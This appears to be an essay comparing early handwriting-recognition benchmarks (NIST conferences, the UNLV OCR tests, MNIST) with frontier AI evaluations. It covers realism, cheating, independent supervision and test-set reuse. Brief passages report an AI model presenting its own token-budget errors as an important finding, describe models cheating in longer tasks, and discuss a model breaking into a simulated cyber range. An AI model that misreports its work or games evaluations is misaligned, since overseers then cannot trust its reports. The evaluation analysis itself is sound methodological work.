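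Testers could plot people's results as a curve too. They could ask each expert for a best answer and a confidence rating after one, four and eight hours, then show the scores beside the model's at several budgets. A developer could then see whether a model matches what an expert does in an hour or in a full day.

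## From isolated characters to real census answers

In all these comparisons, people and machines read characters one at a time, in random order, without neighboring characters for context, and no census office works that way. Geist and colleagues acknowledge that reading isolated characters is useful only as one step in a larger job. The First Conference tested it because the field had long treated it as the "bellwether" of the whole technology's progress. It was also easy to score, since each answer was either right or wrong.

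To read a census answer, a system has to find it on the form, separate its lines, cut them into characters, identify each character, and then use information about likely words to correct the result. The First Conference covered only the identification step. Its organisers concluded that this step was "essentially a solved problem", even though AEG's system still misread 12.7 per cent of lower-case letters. People found those letters hard too, and the organisers expected most of the remaining problems to come from the other steps.

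NIST asked participants to help choose the next test, offering either forms designed to test segmentation or real answers from the 1990 census. They overwhelmingly chose the real answers. This made the Second Conference much more realistic but less useful for diagnosis, because real answers mostly show whether a system got through every step and are worse than purpose-built forms at showing which step failed.

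### Three boxes from the long form

Each test image showed three boxes from the census long form, where people had described their employer's business, their kind of work and their main duties. One possible set of answers, listed in NIST's catalogue, is "hospital", "registered nurse" and "patient care". The systems had to return the text of each answer, including any spelling mistakes.

The first images came from microfilm of forms from all seven regional offices. Householders had filled in some of the forms, and census staff who visited non-responding households had filled in the others. The film images were so poor that several participants dropped out, and the organisers worried that the test measured image clean-up instead of reading. Staff therefore also scanned original paper forms. Only the Jeffersonville, Indiana, office had kept its forms, so the paper test covered just Indiana,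 Illinois, Michigan, Ohio and parts of Missouri. The final test had 9,000 answers from paper and 9,000 from film.

The reference answers for the two halves also differed in quality. For the paper test, two people typed each answer independently, and a third typed it again if they disagreed. Geist and colleagues credit this work to about 30 people from around the Census Bureau. For the film test, NIST used what the census operators had typed in 1990, including their mistakes.

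Participants also received dictionaries, which NIST had built from 132,247 forms of the 1980 census and from the training answers. A system that misreads WAITER as WAITFR can use a dictionary to correct the error. But bigger dictionaries aren't always better. IDIAP, a Swiss research institute, built one with 150,000 phrases that covered about 87 per cent of the test answers. It produced more errors than a dictionary of 20,000 phrases that covered 66 per cent. For every added phrase that appeared in the test, about 20 did not, and these gave the system more wrong answers to choose from.

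Another experiment showed how much a system could gain from knowing the likely answers. The German company CGK added the test's own answers to its dictionaries, and the share of answers it got wrong fell from 50.5 to 38.1 per cent. Grother then corrected those results again with dictionaries that contained only the test answers, and the share fell to 21.0 per cent. The character recognition was the same throughout. A real census office can't have such a dictionary, so these figures only suggest how much a better model of what people write might help.

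### Counting a wrong answer

NIST used two measures to score answers. One was the field error rate, the share of answers that differ from the reference answer in any way. Suppose someone wrote DRIVES TRUCKS, one system returns DRIVES TRUCK, and another returns DROP FORGING. Each system has made one field error, although a clerk could still use DRIVES TRUCK.

The field distance rate gives partial credit. The scoring program lines up the two texts and counts the characters that the system left out, added or replaced:

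field distance rate = (omissions + additions + replacements) / (correct characters + omissions + additions + replacements)

DRIVES TRUCK has 12 correct characters and one omission, so its field distance is 1/13, or about 8 per cent. DROP FORGING has 3 correct characters, one omission and 9 replacements, which gives 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

This is closer to what the Census Bureau needed, but it still scores WAITOR and WRITER as equally good readings of WAITER, even though WRITER would lead to the wrong occupation code. Neither score measures how often that would happen. Geist and colleagues said they couldn't tell which of two systems was more useful if both had the same field distance and one had fewer field errors.

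### Ten groups and the census operators

Twenty-five groups agreed to take part, but only ten submitted results, eight of them on time. Geist and colleagues say the first training disc scared some groups away. AEG and OCR Systems, whose entries had stood out in 1992, were not among the 25. The results therefore give a fair idea of what some strong groups could do, but not of the industry as a whole.

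The table shows percentages for the paper test, using one on-time system from each of five participants. ERIM is the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. The last two columns give the error rate after a system rejects 50 or 60 per cent of the answers.

| Reader | Field error | Field distance | Field error, 50% rejected | Field error, 60% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIM | 39.7 | 18.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
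| CGK | 50.5 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| IDIAP | 52.6 | 33.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| IBM | 75.0 | 44.8 | 56.9 | 49.6 |
| NIST | 75.3 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Census key operators | 8.5 | 1.6 | – | – |

The best system got about two in five answers wrong when it had to answer everything, while the operators who typed in the answers in 1990 got about one in twelve wrong. The operators had the advantage of working from the paper booklets and also typing in the employer's name, which NIST left out of the test to protect people's privacy. DRIVES TRUCKS is easier to read if you know the person works for a trucking company. The systems were also at a disadvantage because they read each of the three boxes separately.

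The scores on single characters were a poor guide to these results. In 1992 IBM's system had made fewer than half as many errors on capitals as NIST's, but on whole answers the two were almost level, each getting about three in four wrong. The results aren't strictly comparable, because both groups may have changed their systems between the tests. Still, a buyer relying on the 1992 scores would have expected a much bigger difference.

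Part of the trouble is that small errors add up. If a system reads each character correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 13 characters of DRIVES TRUCKS right is:

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

But the systems also did worse on each character. IBM, NIST and the University of Bologna submitted results from before dictionary correction, with field distances of 50 to 55 per cent. In 1992 the same three had misread 15 to 20 per cent of isolated lower-case letters. Geist and colleagues thought segmentation was probably the cause. Only 6 per cent of the characters were in joined-up writing, too few to explain the difference. The writers and the image quality had also changed since 1992, which may explain some of it. Still, the designs of the best systems support the segmentation explanation, because they deliberately cut the writing into too many pieces and then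 tried different ways of recombining them.

### A machine and operators together

Although the ERIM system got 39.7 per cent of its answers wrong, Geist and colleagues found that combining it with census operators slightly reduced the operators' error rate. They kept the system's answers for the 40 per cent of fields in which it was most confident and used the operators' answers for the other 60 per cent. The combination got 8.34 per cent of fields wrong, compared with 8.58 per cent for the operators alone.

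The combination was about as accurate as having operators type everything, with two-fifths fewer answers to type. The operators got 116 fields wrong that the combination got right, and the combination got 96 wrong that the operators got right. That gap of 20 isn't convincing evidence of better accuracy, because the rule Yadav and Bottou give for comparing two systems on the same items requires a gap of about 25.

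The same counts show that the arrangement worked because the machine kept the easier answers. Of the roughly 3,600 answers it kept, the machine got about 130 wrong and the operators had got about 150 wrong. The operators' error rate on the 5,400 answers it passed on was about 11.5 per cent, so people also found those answers harder.

The machine probably couldn't have taken on much more of the work. Its error rate was about 17 per cent on the next tenth of the answers, ranked by confidence, and over 40 per cent on the tenth after that. The operators would almost certainly have done better on both.

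Geist and colleagues cautiously concluded from this that machines might now be good enough to make a census cheaper without making it less accurate. They had no figures for the speed or cost of the equipment. The saving in typing time could be well under 40 per cent if the machine was most confident about short, common answers. The result also came from a simulation that NIST put together afterwards from answers it already had, whereas a census office would have to set the cut-off before it knew the error rates.

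Even so, the simulation shows that the machine's usefulness depended on reliable confidence values and on having operators ready to take over, as well as on its error rate. A system with confidence values as poor as OCRSYS's were for digits would have been little help, even if it had made fewer mistakes overall.

### Frontier models at the office

Like the First Conference, frontier benchmarks often use many short, separate tasks that a program can grade. Kelly Hong (2026) reports a test more like the Second Conference in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

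None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82 per cent of the grading criteria on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra satisfied 65 per cent. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Someone choosing between them on the index alone would have had no reason to expect a 17-point gap.

An index can hide such differences because it combines different strengths into one score. Lee breaks down the scores of two earlier models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. An office that needs software gets little benefit from a lead in mathematics.

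The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because tests of real work tend to be small. The first round, which Epoch published in October, had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task, with no human help. With only 11 tasks, one model could lead by 17 points just by doing very well on two tasks that the other completely failed.

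Both leading models scored 65 per cent in the first round, and the round also gives some idea of what that score means. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call it a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

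An error like that makes it hard to divide the work as in the census simulation. Most of the mistakes ERIM's system made were in its low-confidence answers, so operators could ignore the others. If a model is just as confident about a flawed experiment as about a sound one, somebody has to check everything. Using the model can still save time, but less than you would expect from its score.

Epoch's criteria give partial credit, as field distance does. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses the Remote Labor Index, which is closer to field error. The index measures the share of freelance projects on which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system when the index first came out. Differences in scoring may explain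 much of the gap between 15.8 and 65 per cent, although the projects and models also differed.

Partial credit shows progress before a model can finish any task, but a company that wants to hand over a whole job needs the pass rate, which measures how often the result is acceptable. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test after Fable 5.1 could do it on the first try most of the time. Removing tasks that models can already do partly explains why no model passed any of those that remained.

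### A company network without defenders

Realism matters even more when the task is dangerous, but it is also harder to achieve, because nobody can test a model by letting it attack a real company. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its builders hadn't deliberately left a way in.

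Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had taken five months to build, and the institute's chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer.

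Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the model start with extra access. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with attacks.

Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem for predicting real attacks, because a security team might notice an intruder during those 15 hours and shut it out. The extra access is the easiest to deal with, because repeating the test without the error would show how much it mattered, and at $168 a run the model's time would cost little.

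The result shows that stronger security and the absence of a planted route were not enough to stop GPT-6.2 Astra, but it doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-defended company. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Requiring proof from a real attack before tightening safeguards would defeat the purpose of having a threshold.

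### When a failure is reassuring

Suppose instead that a model fails a simple test. Its developer can conclude that the model can't do the dangerous task either if the test is no harder than that task in any respect and the testers got the model's best performance. The model's chance of success at the dangerous task can then be no higher than in the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy illustrate this. If it had the same head start as the newer models, its failures are good evidence that it couldn't have broken into a similar network with defenders, at least with the same tools and budget. They aren't evidence that it couldn't break into a company with weak security, because Zero Energy is too hard to test that. A failure on the easier network from April would be reassuring about many more companies. To rule out a danger, testers should therefore start with the easiest version of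 the task that still includes its essential parts.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails n independent attempts and never succeeds, its true success rate could still be as high as this, with 95 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 failures, the limit is 22 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row. An attacker who can try many companies would be happy with a success rate well below 22 per cent.

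Failing a test of a single step rules out success at the whole task only if there is no way around that step, and it isn't always obvious whether there is. Geist and colleagues point out that people often don't read words by reading single characters, though that step seems essential. Someone who mistakes an isolated 4 for a 9 will rarely misread 49, because each digit is a clue to how the writer forms the other. Similarly, a model that can't answer a textbook question about a laboratory method may be able to look it up, or the user may already know the method.

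A model that fails to carry out an attack on its own could still do two-fifths of the work for a skilled attacker, as ERIM's system did for the operators. Failing an autonomous test therefore doesn't rule out dangerous assistance, and testing for that requires an uplift trial.

Passing a simple test is usually a reason for concern but not proof that a model can do the real task, which may include a step the test left out. The level of concern depends on what is missing. A model that correctly answers questions about network security would still have to do nearly all the work of an attack, whereas one that breaks into Zero Energy mainly has to avoid being caught. When models start to pass the easy tests, those tests are no longer reassuring and testers need more realistic ones, as NIST did after 1992. But realistic tests take longer to build. Zero Energy took five months and lasted for one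 round of models.

For alignment evaluations the directions are reversed, because the reassuring result is a pass. If a model cheats in a short exercise with little to gain, its developer has a clear reason to worry. But a model that behaves well in that exercise may still cheat in a week-long project with a deadline, more access and faulty checks that nobody has noticed. A pass is therefore reassuring only if the test is at least as tempting as the situations in which people will use the model.

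## Who runs the test and what stops a participant cheating

Every machine score from the two conferences depends on the participant's honesty. NIST sent out the test images, and each group sent back a file of answers. Nobody from NIST or the Census Bureau watched the groups produce those files.

### Two weeks alone with the test

In 1992, participants had two weeks with the test disc and could return up to five sets of answers. An answer file contained only a character code for each image, so an answer a person typed looked the same as one from a program.

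Cheating would have been easy. At Geist's pace of about one digit a second, a person could have read all 58,646 digits in about 16 hours. It would have been quicker still to correct only the doubtful ones. Suppose a cheat had a system as good as AEG's, which got 0.67 per cent of the digits wrong once it had rejected the tenth it was least sure of. A person could have read that tenth in under two hours. If the person misread 5 per cent of it, the overall error rate would have been:

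0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

AEG's actual error rate was 3.43 per cent and the best at the conference was 1.56 per cent, so an afternoon of typing could have put its system in first place. Neither conference report suggests that anyone did this, but the procedure would not have revealed it.

The organisers accepted the risk because they wanted to survey the field, not to guide purchases. Wilkinson and colleagues told buyers to rely on proctored tests, which someone other than the participant runs or watches. But some participants wanted NIST itself to run or supervise the next test, because companies would use the results for marketing "whether we like it or not".

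NIST organised the test, scored it and entered its own systems, so it wasn't an entirely neutral supervisor. AT&T and ERIM also entered, and each had an employee on the organising committee. Wilkinson and colleagues state that no participant had seen the test images before receiving the disc, and there is no sign that these groups had an unfair advantage. Still, a participant with a complaint had no independent body to take it to. Under the 1994 rules, the committee had the final say on any unforeseen question, and a group that disagreed could only withdraw.

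### Why secret scores would not have helped

After the 1992 meeting, Geist considered several remedies in an appendix to the conference report. NIST could publish the scores without names, or tell each participant only its own score. Either would make cheating less tempting, because nobody could boast about a published result. But participants would then be unable to discuss why one system did better than another, and the organisers thought they had learned a lot from such discussions.

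Geist also argued that keeping scores secret would only change the form of the dishonesty. Participants may be tempted to add human answers when scores are public and nobody watches the test. If someone watches the test but the scores are secret, they may instead be tempted to lie about their score to a sponsor or customer. Nobody could check such a claim without asking the organisers, who would have to police every such conversation.

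This is a good argument against secret scores, but not against supervision. A supervised test with public scores would deal with both temptations, and Geist's last option came close to that. Participants could choose to have their tests proctored, and anyone who declined would look as if they had something to hide. To save the proctors' time, groups could send their programs to a central site, which would run them through a standard interface. Geist thought the interface might be worth developing but wasn't sure the whole scheme was practical.

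Hardware was one obstacle to supervised testing. The 1992 systems ran on everything from personal computers to custom chips and a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with thousands of processors. Without all of this equipment, a central site would have had to turn some groups away. Some groups might therefore have declined supervision for reasons that had nothing to do with cheating.

NIST was reluctant to lose participants. It had planned to select about 15 groups, but Geist later called the attempt to limit numbers a mistake, because the organisers learned much more from the 26 that returned results. For the same reason, Geist was wary of excluding companies that wouldn't explain how their systems worked. A compromise was to let anyone take the test but admit only the more open groups to the meeting.

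For the Second Conference, NIST again left participants unsupervised but gave them written rules, which Geist and colleagues reprint. The rules banned human classification and correction. Participants could check their results for blunders but had to report the check and any changes. This also relied on honesty, but participants could no longer excuse small corrections as normal practice.

Another rule dealt with groups that might drop out to avoid a bad score. NIST would name every group to which it had sent training materials and say which ones returned no results. The published list includes all 15 that dropped out. Dropping out doesn't prove that a group's system was poor, but readers can see that the ten sets of results came from a larger field. If a developer ran ten safety tests and published only the best three, readers wouldn't know about the other seven unless the developer had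 announced all ten in advance.

### Late entries

NIST was also flexible about deadlines, at first because its email system failed. In 1992 some participants had to split their results into as many as 190 files to get them through the network. NIST's computers then went down over the weekend before the last day. When they came back, the waiting messages arrived at once and crashed the buffer NIST had set up for them. NIST asked participants to resend lost files, then to correct badly formatted ones, and eventually accepted results that were simply late.

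Geist thought that without a deadline, participants wouldn't make the effort to finish before the meeting, but that strict enforcement would have thrown away useful results. NIST therefore put the late results in a separate appendix, along with a few results that groups sent after the meeting to answer questions raised there.

Three of the four late systems came from groups that had also entered on time, and all three groups lowered their error rates on digits. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went from 4.89 to 3.85 per cent, and the Valencia group went from 17.95 to 15.75 per cent. NIST's own late system improved the most on digits but was slightly worse on lower-case letters than NIST's best on-time system.

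For the Second Conference, NIST set two deadlines, one for on-time results and one for late results. The test disc arrived on 1 December 1993, and groups had to get their results to the courier by 15 December to be on time or by 31 January to be accepted as late. Seven of the eight groups that met the first deadline also sent late results, and two groups sent only late ones. Geist and colleagues report that most late entries were significantly better than the same group's on-time entry. IDIAP's field error rate, for example, fell from 52.6 to 42.1 per cent.

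Some groups had finished planned improvements. Others found mistakes after NIST sent out graphs of the on-time scores. CGK noticed that its error rate rose as its program rejected more answers, when the rate should have fallen. The program had been labelling answers it couldn't find on the form as blank, with complete confidence, so it never rejected them.

MCC, a research company in Texas, sent only late results and found its mistake after the conference. Its system had got 66 per cent of answers wrong in its own trials but 86 per cent wrong at the conference. A small change made for the test had caused the program to cut out the wrong parts of the form. After MCC fixed only that error, the system got 71 per cent wrong.

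These late scores are probably a better measure of what the systems could do, but they aren't comparable with the on-time ones. ERIM, which had the best on-time result at 39.7 per cent, sent no late entry. IDIAP's late result of 42.1 per cent looks almost as good, but IDIAP had up to two months with the test images instead of two weeks. The extra time could also have made it easier to correct answers by hand. NIST was right to list the two groups separately.

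In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the later, better result may be the one that matters. If a model fails a cyber test because its tools are faulty and succeeds after the developer fixes them, the success shows what the model can do. Testers should still report both results, because the gap indicates how much the first one understated the model's capability.

### Nevada ran the programs itself

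The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, was already running a central test site while NIST was wondering whether one was practical. According to the *UNLV Information Science Research Institute 1995 annual report* (1995), the university set up the Information Science Research Institute (ISRI) in 1990 with sponsorship from the US Department of Energy. ISRI worked on machine-printed documents, an easier and more commercial problem than handprinting, and tested OCR programs every year from 1992.

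The institute's procedure was almost the opposite of NIST's. Each organisation submitted one version of its program by 15 December 1994 (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995, *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*). The program had to run on a personal computer or a Sun workstation without human help. The institute's own software then ran each program on every page and compared the output with the reference text, so participants never handled their answers and couldn't correct them by hand.

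The first test used 132 pages chosen at random from a Department of Energy database of scientific and technical documents. The fourth used more than 1,500 pages, including business letters and articles from American magazines and newspapers, and a set of Spanish-language newspaper articles. According to *Quarterly Progress Report* (Nartker, 1995), the 785 Department of Energy pages came from a collection of 100,000. Four typists independently entered the reference text for each page.

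Central testing also made it possible to measure speed. In 1992 NIST had asked participants how long their systems took, but the participants timed different parts of the job on different machines, so the answers weren't much use. The Nevada institute ran two of the most accurate programs on the same model of workstation and found that one was 2.3 to 4.4 times as fast as the other.

Having the institute run the programs did not always show them at their best. The institute first ran INM's NeuroTalker at its most accurate setting, as the company had asked, but the program failed on too many pages to stay in the test. INM then asked for a faster, less accurate setting that avoided the failures, which it blamed on a faulty component it had supplied with the program. The lower score was fair for buyers, who might have met the same fault, but it probably understated what the program could do.

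The standard equipment also limited who could enter. Rice and colleagues made an exception for Hewlett-Packard, whose prototype ran only on its own workstation, because the company supplied the machine and helped connect it well before the deadline. Eight organisations took part, compared with 26 at the First Conference. The two tests covered different technologies, so we can't tell how many organisations stayed away because they didn't want to hand over their software.

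Having a copy of the software let the institute test ExperVision's program even though the company didn't enter the fourth test. In September 1995 the institute ran the version it already had on the Department of Energy pages. ExperVision's was the most accurate single program, with 97.81 per cent of characters correct, but the institute's own system, which combined the output of five programs by voting, reached 98.24 per cent. So the Nevada testers, like NIST's, sometimes evaluated their own work. They also asked for these results to be kept private.

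The institute had to pay for all this. In the same report, Nartker was planning a final report to the Department of Energy and looking for other sponsors. AEG and Hewlett-Packard had joined the institute's affiliate programme for industry, and Hewlett-Packard had just taken part in the test. There is no sign that this affected any score, but a tester that needs support from the companies it tests may find it harder to publish bad news about them, even if it runs the software itself.

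NIST eventually adopted central testing too. In its face recognition evaluations, which Grother came to lead, developers send in compiled software and NIST runs it on its own computers, using images the developers never see.

### Developers as their own examiners

Most frontier evaluation is closer to the 1992 conference than to Nevada's test, because the developer usually runs the model and reports the score. In Amazon's 2026 trial of help with attack plans, for example, the company tested its own unreleased model against a standard it had set. Amazon still published an unwelcome result about radiological weapons. This is some evidence that self-testing can work, though outsiders can't know about results a company never publishes.

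Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. They have the model months before anyone else, when it is easiest to change. They can switch off its safeguards and look at private records. OpenAI's forecasts of its models' misbehaviour were more accurate when it used its own users' conversations than when it used a public collection, which is all most outsiders could use. OpenAI can't simply hand over people's private chats. A company also can't easily send a frontier model to a test site, as OCR vendors sent their programs to Las Vegas, because a stolen copy could be valuable and dangerous.

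Critics object that the same company chooses the tests, decides how hard to try and profits from an early release. This conflict of interest is more awkward than the one NIST faced, because the reassuring result in a dangerous-capability evaluation is a low score. A participant cheating in 1992 had to add correct answers, while a developer that wants a low score only has to stop early, use a small token budget or write mediocre instructions. Such weak testing may not be dishonest, since a team that expects its model to fail has little reason to spend another month trying to make it succeed.

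Supervision alone wouldn't stop a developer from putting too little effort into the test, because an observer could watch every run and see nothing improper. The outside tester has to be able to try other tools and larger budgets, or at least judge whether the developer tried hard enough. In alignment evaluations, where a pass is reassuring, the equivalent is letting outsiders choose some of the situations.

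Government institutes do some of this already. The UK AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy network itself. Its tests on that network and the Cambridge laboratory trial with novices both used models with their safeguards off, so both needed the companies' cooperation. Epoch AI can test released models on its own office work without asking anyone, but a test that begins after release starts too late to inform the release decision, and it measures the model with its safeguards on.

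Developers can attach conditions to their cooperation. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. That reason is understandable, and METR learned things it couldn't have found out from the model alone, but readers can't tell whether the review changed the report. NIST faced a similar choice when it decided how much openness to demand from companies that might otherwise not take part.

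A developer can also fairly object that it can't hold back every model for a study as long as the Cambridge trial. But it could give outsiders early access to a near-final version, then let them repeat only the most important tests on the final one.

A version of NIST's two lists might also help. By an agreed date, the outside tester would publish the score it got with its own methods. The developer could then point out mistakes or suggest better tools, and the tester would retest the model and publish the second score beside the first. For a dangerous capability, the higher score would count.

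### Who owns the questions

In the Nevada test, participants sent their programs to the testers, who held the questions. In most outside tests of frontier models, the testers send their questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer may then be able to see the questions, and only its promises and internal controls prevent it from using them. In some of these tests, the developer owns the questions from the start.

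FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is the best-known case. Epoch AI built it with mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. In December OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, far more than any earlier model. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50, which Epoch was still completing.

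Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing this before OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying for their work. Epoch acknowledged it should have pressed harder for the right to tell them. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to want access. Original problems from professional mathematicians are expensive, and a company that pays for them may reasonably want to see where its model goes wrong. Access to the solutions can also help find errors in them. TheoPhysEval's physics specialists discovered mistakes in their own answers only because someone looked closely at the model's. But none of these reasons required keeping the funding secret. And a company that promises not to train on the problems can still use them in other ways, such as to choose between versions of a model.

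When Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent. That doesn't show that OpenAI had misused the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better tools, and that the two tests covered different selections of problems. The released model was also a different version from the one in the announcement. Nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much each difference had contributed to the gap in scores. A neutral tester that ran the same version on the held-out problems, with the same tools and budget, could have settled most of the question.

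## What repeated use did to the NIST and MNIST test sets

When the First Conference began, no participant had seen the test images. That advantage ended when the scores came back, because anyone who then changed a system and reran it on TD1 already knew something about the test. Repeatedly choosing or adjusting systems by their scores on the same items is called test-set reuse. NIST was one of the first to reuse TD1 in this way.

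### NIST's second attempt

After the May 1992 meeting, NIST modified its first system, reducing the error on digits from 7.7 per cent to 5.0. Wilkinson and colleagues called the improvement "striking" and noted that the changes had been easy to make. The old system identified a digit using only the training examples closest to it, while the new one used every example and gave close ones far more weight, as in Grother's experiment. The new system also scaled all characters to the same height and width, corrected their slant and evened out the thickness of their strokes. The error on capitals also fell, from 13.9 per cent to 10.4, but the error on lower-case letters rose slightly, from 18.6 per cent to 20.0.

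It is unclear whether the system had become better at reading digits in general or only at reading those in TD1. NIST trained it on about 56,000 digits from SD3, so it had not learned directly from the test digits. But the group had seen the earlier scores and knew about the students' crossed sevens. The group also had to choose how quickly a vote's weight should fall with distance. If it picked the value that worked best on TD1, the new score would be a little too good.

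A rough calculation shows how little that could matter. If a system's true error rate on such digits is 5 per cent, chance typically moves its score on 58,646 of them by about:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 58,646) ≈ 0.0009

That is 0.09 percentage points. Someone who tried 100 equally good versions and kept the highest-scoring one would gain about 2.5 times as much, or 0.23 points. NIST gained 2.8 points, so nearly all of that gain must have been a real improvement at reading those students' digits.

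The calculation doesn't cover another kind of fitting, in which developers adapt a system to the people who wrote the test samples. Adding crossed sevens to the training data would help the system read digits from other students at the same school, but might do little for digits from the general public. A new sample of students would expose a lucky choice of settings, but developers would need a sample from the system's eventual users to see whether it had become too specialised in students' handwriting.

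### Selling the answers

NIST then sold the test as SD7 for $1,000, with the images on a CD-ROM and the reference answers on a floppy disk. Geist and colleagues report that about a year after the conference, two companies that hadn't taken part sent in unsolicited results. Mitek's covered the digits, and CGK's covered the digits and both sets of letters. Geist and colleagues used these results tentatively when they compared machines with people.

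These late results deserve less trust than the original ones. The 1992 participants had the test images for two weeks, without the answers. A company that had the answers could train on the test set. A nearest-neighbour system would then score almost perfectly, because the closest training example to each test digit would be the digit itself.

Even a company that sees only its total score can work out some of the answers. Suppose its program can't tell whether each of 200 digits is a 4 or a 9. The company changes one of these answers, asks for a new score, and keeps the change if the score goes up. After 200 tries it has the right answers to all of them, but the program is no better at reading digits. Nothing suggests that Mitek or CGK did anything like this, but the scores alone couldn't rule it out.

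NIST was more careful with the Second Conference's test. It put the reference answers on a public server so that participants could study their mistakes, and it offered to score new results from anyone who bought the images. Geist and colleagues warned that these later scores would not mean the same as the original ones, and that the offer would only keep the scoring uniform and let NIST follow the field's progress. CGK had already shown how valuable the answers could be when it added them to its dictionaries.

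NIST kept back enough census material for another test, in case systems improved enough to justify one. It also appears to have held back forms from another 500 high school students. It could have checked whether its 1992 improvement was real or lucky by running the old and new systems on digits from those students, whose writing nobody had tuned to. But nobody can learn from data while it is held back, and it is completely fresh only the first time someone uses it.

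The original test images became training material. NIST describes SD19, its 1995 collection, as its "entire corpus of training materials" for reading handprint. The collection includes every image from SD3 and SD7, which NIST later discontinued.

### Mixing the writers

The makers of MNIST had meanwhile found another use for the same digits. Participants in the First Conference had disliked the mismatch between the practice material and the test. According to Geist and colleagues, they overwhelmingly wanted the next conference's training data to be more like its test data. LeCun, Cortes and Burges wanted something similar for their own experiments, so that a method's score wouldn't depend on which group happened to be in which set. Yadav and Bottou reprint their recipe, which had three main steps:

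1. NIST had scrambled the order of the students' digits. The makers sorted them by writer again and put the first 250 students in the new training set and the other 250 in the test set. This gave each set nearly 30,000 digits.
2. They filled each set up to 60,000 with Census workers' digits from SD3. For the training set they started at the first image, and for the test set they started at image 35,000.
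3. They shrank each digit to fit a box 20 pixels square, using shades of grey to smooth the edges. They then placed it in a 28-by-28 image with its centre of gravity in the middle.

No writer's digits appear in both MNIST's training set and its test set, and in each set about half the digits come from students and half from Census workers. This design was sensible for comparing methods, but it removed the distribution shift that NIST had found. A system trained on MNIST has seen digits from both groups, so its test score doesn't show how well it would read digits from a third.

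The score also averages over an easy group of writers and a hard one. Yadav and Bottou note that the Census workers' digits in the test are very clean and cause few of the errors. If they caused none, a network with an overall error rate of 0.82 per cent would get 1.64 per cent of the students' digits wrong, and a buyer whose customers wrote like the students would see that higher rate.

The makers then cut the test set from 60,000 digits to 10,000, possibly because the full set was slow to process on the computers of the time. Of the digits they kept, 5,001 seem to be a random selection from the 250 students, about 20 from each. The other 4,999 are consecutive images from SD3, written by only 48 Census workers, about 104 digits each. The remaining 50,000 test digits were never distributed and were eventually lost.

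A hundred digits from one person are less informative than one digit from each of a hundred people, because someone who writes one strange 4 will probably write more of them. Grother's results give an idea of how much this matters. That experiment scored blocks of 50 Census workers, with about 5,345 digits in each, and found an average error rate of 1.7 per cent. If the errors had been independent, chance would have given the blocks a standard deviation of about:

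√(0.017 × 0.983 / 5,345) ≈ 0.0018

The actual figure was 0.3 percentage points rather than 0.18, which suggests that errors cluster by writer. If so, the 4,999 digits from 48 Census workers measure the error rate roughly as precisely as about 1,800 digits from 1,800 different workers would.

### Recovering 50,000 digits

Hundreds of publications reported results on the same 10,000 digits. Many researchers worried that their methods had gradually adapted to this small test set, and that the falling error rates were partly an illusion. They could check this with the lost digits, because no one could have tuned a method to digits they had never seen.

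Yadav and Bottou had to reconstruct the lost MNIST test digits from NIST's original images. The recipe for MNIST left out important details, such as how the makers had cropped and shrunk the images, and following it exactly produced a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few. Yadav and Bottou started by matching a few recognisable digits, such as the lightest zero, between their version and MNIST, then adjusted their processing until the grey pixels agreed. Next they used an algorithm to pair up all the digits in the two training sets and examined the worst matches. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that the makers had removed.

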